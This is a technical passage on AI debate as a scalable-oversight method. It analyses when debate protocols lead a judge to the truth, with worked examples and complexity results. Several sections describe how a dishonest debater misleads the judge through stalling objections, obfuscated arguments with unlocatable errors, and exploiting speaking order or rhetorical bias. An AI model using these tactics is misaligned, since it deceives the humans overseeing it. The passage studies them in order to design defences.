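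The debaters cannot lie about features. Kovařík and Carey justify this assumption by letting the listener check one feature per debate. If a debater lied, the opponent could point to the lie, and the listener could check that feature and penalise the liar. The listener knows how probable each state is and calculates the average exactly. Their only mistake is to ignore that a debater chose the evidence.

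Once the debaters have picked different answers, the one with the higher answer tries to raise the estimate and the other tries to lower it. Let LOW be the estimate when both play well and the debater pushing downwards speaks last, and HIGH the estimate when both play well and the debater pushing upwards speaks last. LOW is never above HIGH, because a debater who speaks last can use any plan that would work when speaking first.

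The best answers to defend are exactly those from LOW to HIGH. Because a coin decides the order, each debater faces an estimate of LOW half the time and HIGH half the time, whichever side they take, so they want an answer with the smallest total distance from LOW and HIGH. If LOW is 0.3 and HIGH is 0.5, every answer in between has a total distance of 0.2, while an answer of 0.6 has a total distance of 0.4. Whether the debate leads to the true value therefore depends on how close LOW and HIGH are to it.

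### How many rounds are enough

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, *N* rounds are enough. Either debater alone can reveal all the relevant features, and the estimate then equals the true value whatever else the listener has seen. Each debater can therefore stop the other from moving the final estimate away from the true value. LOW and HIGH both equal that value, so both debaters defend it. This holds even if the listener's starting probabilities aren't sensible, because they no longer matter once every relevant feature is known.

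The guarantee does not extend to questions with one more relevant feature. Kovařík and Carey prove that for some questions that depend on *N* + 1 features, an *N*-round debate has an error of 1, the largest possible, in the worst state. For others, the average error is 1/2. These results concern badly chosen questions, and many questions need fewer rounds than they have features. Three kinds of question cause problems.

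#### One side has to prove everything

Suppose the answer is 1 only if six particular features all equal 1, and the debate has five rounds. In a state where all six do equal 1, the honest debater can reveal only five of them. The opponent spends all five turns on irrelevant features, so the sixth is never revealed.

The size of the final error depends on what the listener expects of the sixth feature. If each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the estimate finishes at 1/2. If a feature equals 1 only 1% of the time, the estimate finishes at 0.01, and the error is 0.99. To get an error of exactly 1, Kovařík and Carey let each feature be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The chance that the last feature is exactly 1 is then zero, so the first five leave the listener's estimate at 0.

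The worst case can be very rare. If each of the six features is equally likely to be 0 or 1, all six equal 1 in one state out of 64. In every other state, the debater defending 0 can settle the debate by showing a feature that equals 0. The average error is therefore 1/128, or less than 1%. Even in the worst case, the debate moves the listener's estimate from 1/64 to 1/2, closer to the true value of 1.

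A more suspicious listener could easily settle the debate after one argument. They could ask the debater defending 0 to show a single feature that equals 0, and rule for the other side if the debater showed none. The face-value listener fails because they draw no conclusion when a debater spends five turns on irrelevant features.

#### Partial evidence is worthless

The second kind of question asks about *parity*, or whether an odd number of the relevant features equal 1. Suppose again that each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Until the debaters have revealed every relevant feature, the count is equally likely to be odd or even, so the listener's estimate stays at 1/2. With *N* + 1 relevant features, either debater can keep the estimate at 1/2 by showing only irrelevant ones. The best answer for both debaters is then 1/2. Since the true value is always 0 or 1, the error is 1/2 in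 every state, not just in a rare one.

The listener sees 2*N* features in this debate, enough to include all *N* + 1 that matter. A listener who could order each debater to reveal a particular half of those would get the right answer. The debate doesn't make the listener's estimate any worse, though, since the estimate was 1/2 before the debate began.

If most features equal 0, the listener becomes confident and keeps changing sides. Suppose there are five relevant features, each with a 1% probability of equalling 1, and all five equal 1. As the debaters reveal them one by one, the listener's estimate that an odd number of them equal 1 goes from 5% to 96%, 3%, 98%, 1% and finally 100%. Each reveal surprises the listener, who still expects the remaining features to equal 0. Such a state is extremely unlikely if the listener's probabilities are correct, but Kovařík and Carey warn that this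 behaviour might become normal if those probabilities are wrong.

#### A cheap objection takes time to answer

In the third case, the dishonest debater stalls. Suppose a claim is true unless a certain problem exists without its remedy. Both the problem and the remedy are very unlikely, so a listener who has heard of neither ignores them. Here both exist, so the claim is true. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the listener's estimate of the probability that the claim is true drops to nearly zero, because a remedy is so unlikely. The honest debater must then use a turn to reveal the remedy, which restores the estimate to its earlier level.

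One such exchange uses up one of each side's arguments, but only the honest debater needed that argument for something else. The dishonest debater can also raise several problems, or choose one whose remedy has several parts. If the honest debater needs six facts to establish the claim, ten rounds are normally enough. Two problems with three-part remedies, which the dishonest debater can raise in two turns, would bring the honest debater's total to 12 arguments.

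In this model, a listener could defend against stalling by ignoring an argument that reveals a problem unless the objector also gives one that reveals a missing part of the remedy. If the problem really has no remedy, the objector can prove it with these two arguments. If the objector gives only the first, the honest debater has nothing to answer. Kovařík and Carey instead suggest a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but they note that this could be harder to judge than the original question.

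### The five-aspect dispute at face value

The five-aspect majority dispute shows how much accuracy a listener can lose by ignoring selection. The following count is new and does not appear in Kovařík and Carey's paper. Each debater reveals up to a fixed number of favourable aspects, and the listener treats every unseen aspect as equally likely to support either side. The listener then rules for whichever debater has revealed more aspects, or tosses a coin if they are tied.

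With one argument per side, both debaters have an aspect to present in 30 of the 32 states. The listener hears one for each side and tosses a coin, so he makes 15 mistakes on average. With two per side, he decides correctly in the 12 states where one debater has at least four of the five aspects, but the 20 three-to-two states all end in a two-two tie, so he makes 10 mistakes on average. With three per side, only the debater with a majority can present three, and the listener makes no mistakes.

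| Arguments per side | Mistakes at face value | Mistakes when reading as many reports without debaters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

With two arguments in total, an opening and a reply, the face-value listener makes fifteen mistakes, while the best rule makes three. This listener would do better to read two reports picked in advance, without hearing the debaters at all. A debater with only two good reports can show one just as easily as a debater with four, so the exchange looks almost the same in every state. Reports picked in advance more often favour the side that deserves to win.

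A naive listener who hears both sides sometimes does better than this. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model a civil trial in which each party pays to produce statistical evidence and then presents a selection of it. The jury is prejudiced and treats the selection as a random sample, yet it reaches the decision that full information would justify, as long as both parties choose to produce evidence. The parties decide how much evidence to produce, and a cap of one argument each removes this difference in quantity between a strong case and a weak one.

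*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* gives an example of how the form of the limit matters. Two advocates hold many measurements of a quantity, and the right estimate is their average, 5. One fifth of the measurements are 9 and the rest are 4. The advocate who wants a high estimate shows only nines, and the other shows only fours. The listener averages the measurements they see, so if each advocate fills half of the available space, the listener's estimate is 6.5.

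Under the paper's own rule, an advocate who withholds a measurement loses the space it would have taken. Nines are rare, so the first advocate can use only a fifth of their space, while the second can use four fifths. The listener sees 20% nines and 80% fours and correctly arrives at 5. The advocates are as selective as before, but the amount each side shows now reflects how much favourable evidence it has.

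Real listeners probably fall somewhere between suspicion and complete naivety. The same paper cites experiments in which people made too little allowance for selection, but notes that these do not show that people make none. Real listeners also respond to how an argument sounds as well as to what it proves, a weakness the model leaves out. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective mystery. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra words or a logical fallacy. The device shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

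### Independent evidence

Debate works better for a face-value listener when each argument counts separately, as in a list of pros and cons. Kovařík and Carey model this with a hidden yes-or-no fact and features that are independent of one another once we fix whether the fact is true, as the answers of separate survey respondents might be. The right answer is the probability of "yes" that a listener would give after seeing every feature.

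Each feature then multiplies the odds of "yes" by a fixed number. The feature's *strength* is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so we can add strengths together. Evidence of strength 1 doubles the odds, evidence of strength 2 quadruples them, and evidence for "no" has negative strength. Starting from even odds, a total strength of +2 gives odds of four to one, or an 80% probability of "yes".

A feature's strength doesn't depend on what else the listener has heard, so each debater shows the strongest evidence for their side, and the order of speaking makes no difference. LOW and HIGH are equal, and the debaters have a single best answer to defend. The error, measured on the same scale, is the difference between the total strengths of the evidence each side has left out. If each side has left out evidence with a total strength of 4, the listener's estimate is exactly right.

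But the error need not shrink steadily as the debate gets longer. In another example that is not from Kovařík and Carey, side A has one piece of evidence of strength 5 and ten of strength 1, while side B has four of strength 3. Side A's evidence adds up to 15 and side B's to 12, so A is right, with odds of eight to one. After its fourth round, B has only irrelevant features left to show.

| Rounds | Shown by A | Shown by B | Estimate that A is right |
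|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 20% |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 6% |
| 7 | 11 | 12 | 33% |
| 8 | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| 9 | 13 | 12 | 67% |
| 11 | 15 | 12 | 89% |

Side A wins with one round, loses with three and wins again with nine. A listener who lengthened the debate from one round to four would go from a correct verdict to a confident but wrong one. A committed listener could ignore the extra arguments, but the face-value listener has to count whatever the debaters show. The example is built to show this effect, but the same thing can happen whenever one side has many small points and the other has a few large ones.

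#### Stopping early

If the debaters show their strongest evidence first, the listener can sometimes end the debate before the last round. Each debater's later arguments can then be no stronger than the one they have just made. If the losing debater could not catch up even with arguments of that strength in every remaining round, further debate would not change the verdict.

In the example above, suppose the debate is due to last seven rounds. After four, A is behind by 4 and has just shown evidence of strength 1. Three more rounds can add at most 3 to A's total, so the listener can stop and rule for B. The full seven rounds would give the same verdict, but that verdict is wrong. Stopping early saves the listener time but does not make the debate more accurate.

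A similar calculation can warn the listener that the verdict is unsafe. If they know how many relevant features nobody has shown, they can multiply this number by the strength of the stronger of the two latest arguments. The true total can differ from the current one by no more than the result. After five rounds of the example, A is behind by 3 and six relevant features remain unseen. A's latest argument had strength 1, and B's was irrelevant. The true total could therefore be as high as 3 in A's favour, and in this example it is. The listener would know only that a verdict for B might be wrong.

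### When later features matter less

Kovařík and Carey's other favourable case is a question whose features come in a known order of importance. This is the version in which an argument reveals one binary digit, and a debater must reveal the earlier digits of a feature first. Moving the first feature across its whole range changes the answer by at most *L*/2, where *L* is a fixed number. The second feature can change the answer by at most *L*/4, the third by at most *L*/8, and so on. (In mathematical terms, *f* is Lipschitz continuous with constant *L*, for a distance that gives each feature half the weight of the one before.)

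An honest debater can now narrow down the answer in batches. The first batch is the first digit of feature 1. The second is the next digit of feature 1 and the first digit of feature 2. The third is the next digit of each of those and the first digit of feature 3. After *n* batches, which take *n*(*n* + 1)/2 arguments, each of the first *n* features can still change the answer by at most *L*/2ⁿ⁺¹, and all the later features together by at most *L*/2ⁿ. The error is therefore at most

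*L*(*n* + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

The opponent cannot undo this, because revealing other digits only narrows the range further. Like the guarantee for *N* relevant features, this one holds because either debater can bring the listener close to the truth without the other's help.

Kovařík and Carey give the maximum error after *N* rounds as *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. The last step of their proof drops a factor of *n*, and the formula understates the maximum error for some short debates. For one round, the formula gives a maximum of *L*/2, but the error can come close to 3*L*/4 if the listener starts out nearly certain that the features have low values and they are in fact all high. For 66 or more rounds, the bound derived above is at least as strict as the published one, so the published formula also holds. The table uses *L* = 1.

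| Rounds | Published bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 66 | 0.0039 | 0.0032 |

Even with the correction, a debate can get close to the right answer long before the listener has seen every feature, provided that everyone knows which features could still matter and by how much. The problem questions above break this condition. In the parity case the last feature matters as much as the first, and in the stalling case a feature that seemed unimportant turns out to decide the answer.

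### When the verdict depends on who speaks last

A listener usually can't tell from a single debate which kind of question they are facing. Kovařík and Carey propose checking whether the result changes when the debaters speak in the opposite order.

Suppose the question is whether exactly one of two rare events has happened. Each event has a 1% probability, independently of the other. Both have happened, so the true answer is no. Each debater may make one argument. If the debater for "yes" speaks last, they reveal one event, and the listener becomes 99% convinced because the other event seems unlikely. If the debater for "no" speaks last, the debater for "yes" would be wrong to reveal one event, because the opponent would then reveal the other. Both debaters therefore show something irrelevant, and the listener's estimate stays at its initial 2%.

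LOW is 2% here and HIGH is 99%. Every answer between them is equally good for the debaters, so they may defend one at either end. The true value cannot be close to both ends, so good play can produce an error of at least half the gap, which is 48.5 percentage points. If the debaters defend different answers in this range, the one who speaks last gains a payoff equal to the difference between their answers. Kovařík and Carey conclude that a debate is "probably far from truth-promoting" if reversing the speaking order makes a significant difference.

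A large last-mover advantage is a reason to distrust a debate, but a small one doesn't show that the debate is reliable. When one side has to prove six features, the estimate is the same in either order, yet it can be as wrong as possible. The same is true of the parity question with evenly balanced features, and of the third round of the example in which side A loses despite being right.

Speaking order can affect real listeners in other ways. Kovařík and Carey mention that the first speaker may have the advantage in some realistic debates by framing the issue. In the detective experiment, Liu and colleagues found that people identified the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the debates without rhetorical devices, the figures were 75% and 32%. But the speaking order was the same in every version of a given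 story, and accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across the four stories, so some of the difference may come from the stories.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct test with language models that decide legal disputes. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials. If each dispute has one right answer, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong whenever they differ. A model that changes its verdict in 58% of cases must then be wrong at least 29% of the time, averaged over both orders. Some of the changes came from general instability rather than a steady preference for the first or second party. That instability is a problem with the listener and may have little to do with the length of the debate.

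### Claims that the other side could dispute

The main weakness of the feature debate as a model of AI debate is that debaters can only reveal single features and cannot make a broad claim for the opponent to dispute. The listener can therefore use at most 2*N* features, which severely limits the questions that a short debate can settle. Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate as a richer exchange, in which a short transcript could stand for a much larger body of possible arguments.

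The three failures are valid counterexamples for debates in which the debaters take turns revealing facts, but they do not prove that a debate with disputable claims would fail on the same questions. For example, if the honest debater could claim that all six features equal 1 and challenge the opponent to name an exception, the five-round debate about them would need only one exchange. Harder questions might still cause similar difficulties, since a true answer may need more support than a debate has room for.

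Kovařík and Carey acknowledge the omission. They say high-level claims seem critical for the success of debate and recommend adding them to the model. A debater who contradicted an earlier claim would then lose the debate. They suggest representing the claims as points in a network that records how the truth of one affects the probability of others, although they admit such networks are hard to build and require a lot of computation.

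They illustrate the idea with a picture of either a dog or a cat. The listener can inspect only one pixel of it. One debater says a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other replies that it is a collar on a white cat. The debaters then disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture, until one says a particular pixel is white and the other says it is brown. The listener can then decide the winner by looking at that pixel.

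## Hearing long claims but checking little

The listener settles the dispute about the dog and the cat by checking one pixel, however much the debaters have said about the rest of the picture. The debates in this section also limit what the listener checks but not how much the debaters say. Debaters can make *claims*, which are statements without proof and may be false. The opponent can *challenge* a claim by pointing to the part that is false, and the listener then checks that part.

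### Listing three aspects and checking one

Glazer and Rubinstein describe such a debate in a remark near the end of their May 2000 draft. Debater 1 lists three aspects as favorable without proving any of them. Debater 2 wins only by proving that one of the three supports debater 2. In the state (1, 1, 2, 2, 1), debater 1 lists aspects 1, 2 and 5, and debater 2 cannot disprove any of them. In the state (1, 1, 2, 2, 2), every list of three contains aspect 3, 4 or 5, so debater 2 can always disprove an entry. The verdict is right in all 32 states, and the listener never sees more than one proven fact.

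When debaters could only show aspects, a limit of one argument led to at least ten mistakes. The unproven list removes these mistakes because the listener learns which three aspects debater 1 is relying on, and debater 2 would disprove any false entry. The method also works for larger disputes. With 101 aspects, debater 1 lists 51, and debater 2 still needs to disprove only one.

The earlier variant in which debater 1 may truthfully concede an aspect also avoids all mistakes, because its ten openings match the ten triples, but this match is specific to five aspects. With seven aspects, there are 14 possible claims and concessions but 35 sets of four aspects that form a bare majority. Each opening can serve only one of those sets without also letting an undeserving debater win, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Letting debater 1 open with a list of four aspects provides exactly the 35 openings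 needed.

The list works only if debater 2 has the disproof. Suppose again that, for each aspect, the debater it supports has the proof with probability 0.9. If debater 1 doesn't know which proofs are missing, the expected number of mistakes is about 1.05 out of 32, compared with 3.0 when debater 1 had to prove three aspects. If debater 1 does know, they can fill the list with false entries that debater 2 can't disprove, and the expected number rises to 3.0 again. These counts are new. All the mistakes now favour debater 1, whereas before they all favoured debater 2.

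### What an extra round adds

Irving and colleagues illustrate the value of extra rounds with a choice of holiday. One debater, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, replies with Bali. If the listener can correctly compare any two destinations, these two statements are enough to find the best one, because Alice loses if Bob can name a better place. But the listener may not notice a problem with Bali. Alice uses a third statement to point out that the listener's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob uses a fourth to reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

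The debaters follow a single line through a large tree of possible arguments rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. Each has a reason to pick the line that is worst for the other. If both argue as well as possible, the result of that line shows who would win the whole tree.

To measure what such debates can settle, Irving and colleagues replace the human listener with a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The program reads the whole debate. The debaters have unlimited computing power but can make only a limited number of statements.

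| Number of statements | When the answer is "yes" | Questions the listener can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The listener can work it out alone | P |
| 1 | Alice has a statement that proves it | NP |
| 2 | Alice has a statement that survives every reply | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| 3 | Alice has a statement such that, for every reply, she has an answer | Third level |
| Any fixed number *n* | The same pattern with *n* steps | Level *n* |
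| Grows polynomially with the question | The same pattern, with more steps for longer questions | PSPACE |

P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those whose "yes" answers have a proof that such a program can check, such as whether some route through fifty cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Each further statement in the debate adds another "for every reply" or "there is an answer" and moves up one level. Computer scientists generally expect every level to contain questions that the level below does not, but nobody has proved this.

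PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is counting the primes up to a very large number. A debate about the count repeatedly halves the dispute. As a small example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

| Disputed range | Primes Alice claims | How she divides them | Half that Bob disputes |
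|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The listener checks that Alice's numbers add up, and then that 15 is 3 × 5. If a total is too high, at least one of its halves must be too high, so Bob always has something to dispute. Getting from sixteen numbers down to one takes four halvings, and getting there from the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far too many for any computer to examine, takes only a thousand. In a thousand rounds of a feature debate, the listener would learn about at most 2,000 features. The debate about numbers can cover more because Alice can make a claim about a whole range at once.

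### Counting the bits the listener reads

The listener in this model still has to read every statement. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how much of the debate the listener can skip. The debaters now argue over the value of a fixed function *f* of *n* yes-or-no facts, each written as a 1 or a 0. One debater argues that the value is 0 and the other that it is 1. After they write their statements, the listener makes *queries*, each of which reads one bit of the facts or the transcript. The listener can choose each query based on the bits they have already read.

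The *debate query complexity* of *f* is the smallest number of queries that lets the honest debater secure the right verdict, whatever the facts are and whatever strategy the dishonest debater uses. The transcript can be any length.

If the answer can depend on any of the *n* facts, the listener needs more than log *n* queries (all logarithms here are to base 2). The first query is always in the same place, the second can be in one of two places, and the third in one of four, so a listener with ℓ queries can look in at most 2^ℓ − 1 different places. These must include every fact, because otherwise a dishonest debater could write what an honest one would write if a fact the listener never checks were different, and the listener could not tell. With a million facts, the listener needs at least 20 queries.

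#### Cross-examination

The best general method comes close to this minimum. Any calculation on yes-or-no facts can be written as a *circuit*, a list of simple steps called gates. Here, each gate combines two bits into one, for example by giving 1 only if both inputs are 1. The debate then has three stages.

1. Alice, who argues for 0, writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob, who argues for 1, writes down the number of one gate.
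3. The listener reads that number, Alice's output for that gate and the gate's two inputs. Bob wins if the output is wrong, or if the gate is the final one and Alice has written 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

In a circuit with *s* gates, Bob's gate number is about log *s* bits long. The listener reads it and three more bits, about log *s* + 3 in total.

Computing the majority of three aspects needs only four gates. Let 1 mean that an aspect supports Bob, and suppose the aspects are 1, 0 and 1, so Bob deserves to win.

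| Gate | Rule | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aspects 1 and 2 are both 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Aspect 1 or aspect 2 is 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Gate 2 and aspect 3 are both 1 | 1 |
| 4 (final) | Gate 1 or gate 3 is 1 | 1 |

Alice has to write 0 for gate 4, since Bob would otherwise point to her own 1. She has to make an error somewhere, though she can choose where.

| Alice's outputs for gates 1 to 4 | Bob points to | What the listener finds |
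|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | Gate 4 | Inputs 0 and 1 should give 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | Gate 3 | Inputs 1 and 1 should give 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Gate 2 | Inputs 1 and 0 should give 1 |

In the last row, gates 3 and 4 follow correctly from the false output of gate 2, so a listener who looked only at the end of the calculation would find no error. If the aspects were 1, 0 and 0 instead, Alice could truthfully write 0, 1, 0, 0, and Bob would lose whichever gate he chose.

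The listener reads five bits here, two for the gate number and three for the gate. Reading all three aspects would take only three bits, so the method is pointless for such a small dispute. With a million aspects, a majority vote takes roughly five million gates. Alice then writes five million bits, and the listener reads 26. The gate number takes up 23 of these, which a person would read as a seven-digit number, and the other three are used to check one step of simple logic.

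Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a debate with shorter statements, in which the debaters trace a path back from the final gate to a single fact. Bob picks an input he says is 1 at each "or" gate, and Alice picks one she says is 0 at each "and" gate. When the aspects are 1, 0 and 1, Bob starts at gate 4 and picks gate 3. If Alice then picks gate 2, Bob picks aspect 1, and the listener sees that its value is 1. The listener reads every choice and the fact at the end, so the number of queries is at most the circuit's depth (the number of gates in its longest chain) plus one.

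With the path, Alice doesn't have to write out every gate, but the listener can need more queries. For a calculation with about a million gates and a depth of 1,000, following the path takes up to 1,001 queries, while cross-examination takes 23.

#### From long debates to short checks

Cross-examination can also replace the listener's own work. Suppose the debaters have finished a long debate that a program could judge in polynomial time. Alice writes out every step the program would take to reach its verdict, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The listener checks that step instead of running the program. If the program corresponds to a circuit with *m* gates, the listener needs only log *m* + 3 queries.

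Debates with polynomial-time listeners can settle every question in PSPACE, so all of these questions need only a number of queries proportional to log *n*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse. A listener who makes so few queries can look in only polynomially many places. The debaters can leave out any round the listener never looks at, and a table of polynomial size can describe everything the listener might do. Such listeners can therefore settle exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly, where "/poly" means that the computer may also use a table of this size prepared in advance for each length of question.

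The paper concludes that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the question. But 20 is the minimum for any question that depends on all million bits, and cross-examination uses more when the judging takes more steps. It uses 26 queries for the majority vote, and 43 if the circuit has a trillion gates. These numbers are still tiny compared with the length of the transcript.

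A listener who can toss coins and may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least log *n* − 3 queries. It may be very hard to prove that any particular question in NP needs many more than log *n*. A proof that one needs log *n* + 6 would show that its circuits need at least 8*n* gates, while the best lower bound Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit question is about 5*n*.

### Errors that neither debater can find

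In the small circuit, Bob finds the false output by redoing the calculation, which takes him about as much work as writing it out took Alice. The prime-counting debate is harder for him, because he needs to know the true number of primes in each range. If he knows only that the total is wrong, he has to guess each time which half to dispute. When Alice's only false statement about a single number is that 15 is prime, his guesses lead him to it one time in 16. With the numbers up to 2ⁿ, he would succeed one time in 2ⁿ.

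The theorems above avoid this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that the problem had come up when people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often give a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, even though both knew that the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

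They also describe how to make one. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports their answer, then repeats this with many other subclaims. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent subclaims of this kind are all true is about one in a thousand. But the debater who made them up doesn't know which are false, and the opponent may not either.

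A simpler example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, so the honest debater says that it has smaller factors. The dishonest debater says that it has no factors below some number *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but a debater who could repeatedly tell which one is false could factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

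The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the proof that the test works, saying that some step must be wrong without naming it. The listener then faces two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error somewhere. Almost every step of the dishonest argument is correct, so checking a few steps rarely distinguishes it from the honest one, in which every step is correct.

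Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence that there isn't one. They saw no such difference in the physics debates, where the honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. Two of these debates had around 30 subquestions with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater on the smallest subquestions, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

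Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computing, the listener can rely only on conclusions in MA. These have proofs of manageable length that a checker with limited time could verify, perhaps using random checks. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) design debates that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. This is practical for a calculation with five million gates, but not for an argument too large for anyone to write down.

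### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) propose a debate in which Bob doesn't need to find the error. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

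Alice gains points when Bob's probability is wrong in the direction she named and loses points when it is wrong in the other direction, in proportion to his error. In each earlier round she can also score by predicting how Bob's new probabilities will differ from his previous one. Later rounds count for more, so Bob can't profit by lying at first and switching to the truth near the end.

Suppose Alice's claim is false because one of its ten subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the one where it is false. Her average gain is zero, and saying "too high" does no better, so Alice can't benefit from an error that neither debater can locate.

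However, Bob can give the same probabilities when all ten subclaims are true. He says that exactly one of them is false and that he doesn't know which, so the main claim must be false. An honest Alice can pick any subclaim and say "too low", but she gains only 0.1. With 99 subclaims that must all be true, she would gain about 0.01. When each of these subclaims has 99 subclaims of its own, Bob can make his error on each one even smaller.

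#### The stability condition

The protocol therefore requires an honest Alice to have an argument whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to small errors. An argument is *ρ-stable* ("rho-stable") if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

Suppose a conclusion holds if most of the studies in a large field support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn it, at least a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, or a quarter of those that support it. Bob can't make the conclusion look certainly false unless he is off by at least 25 percentage points on some study, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead depended on 99 steps all being correct, he could do it with an error of about one percentage point on each step, so ρ would be 99.

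*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about a debate with *d* levels of subclaims. If Alice knows the right answers and has a ρ-stable argument, she can secure an average score of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any Bob. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with only moderately more computing power than she has can hold her average score to about that figure multiplied by the proportion of questions she answers correctly, so lying on half the questions roughly halves the score she can expect.

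The second result holds whether or not Alice's argument is stable. If her answer is true but she has no stable argument for it, she can still lose. The protocol protects against dishonest claims but rejects some true ones, and those rejections also count as mistakes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected version uses the definition above but still leaves much unproved.

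- The guarantee against a dishonest Alice is an average over many questions, so the verdict on a single question can be wrong.
- The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs to know the true answers. Whether training would find him is a separate matter.
- The bound on Bob's size grows very fast with the number of subclaims. With ten subclaims per step, one of its factors is 2³⁰, or about a billion.
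- The difference in Alice's scores can be small. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest score that the theorem guarantees is only 1/256.

Brown-Cohen and Irving say that their work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Their 2025 version shows that such arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support each basic claim. The listener would then need some reason to believe that the evidence is independent.

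### How many judgments a sensitive argument needs

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol that works for the same class of questions. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If a few wrong answers would change the conclusion too easily, Bob objects that the argument is too *sensitive*, and Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and they continue with that one. After *d* levels, a person judges whether Alice's last answer is right.

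Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this condition, and it plays the same role as ρ above. Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers weigh at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

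The list of three aspects has a sensitivity of 3. If one entry is false and debater 2 doesn't know which, debater 2 can find it a third of the time by picking at random. A list of four has a sensitivity of 2, because two entries would have to be false before the majority changed.

Over *d* levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. An honest Alice never loses, so the listener can repeat the debate many times and rule against her as soon as she loses. The next table gives new figures for three-level arguments with the same sensitivity at each level.

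| What Alice claims at each level | Sensitivity | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of a large set of papers support the conclusion | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 steps are correct | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

Each debate ends with one human judgment. In the first row, the listener can be fairly sure of the answer after a few hundred judgments, even though there are 970,299 basic claims. In the last row, checking every claim once would be quicker than judging enough debates to be that sure.

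This Bob can follow the same rule against every Alice, unlike the Bob in prover-estimator debate. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average.

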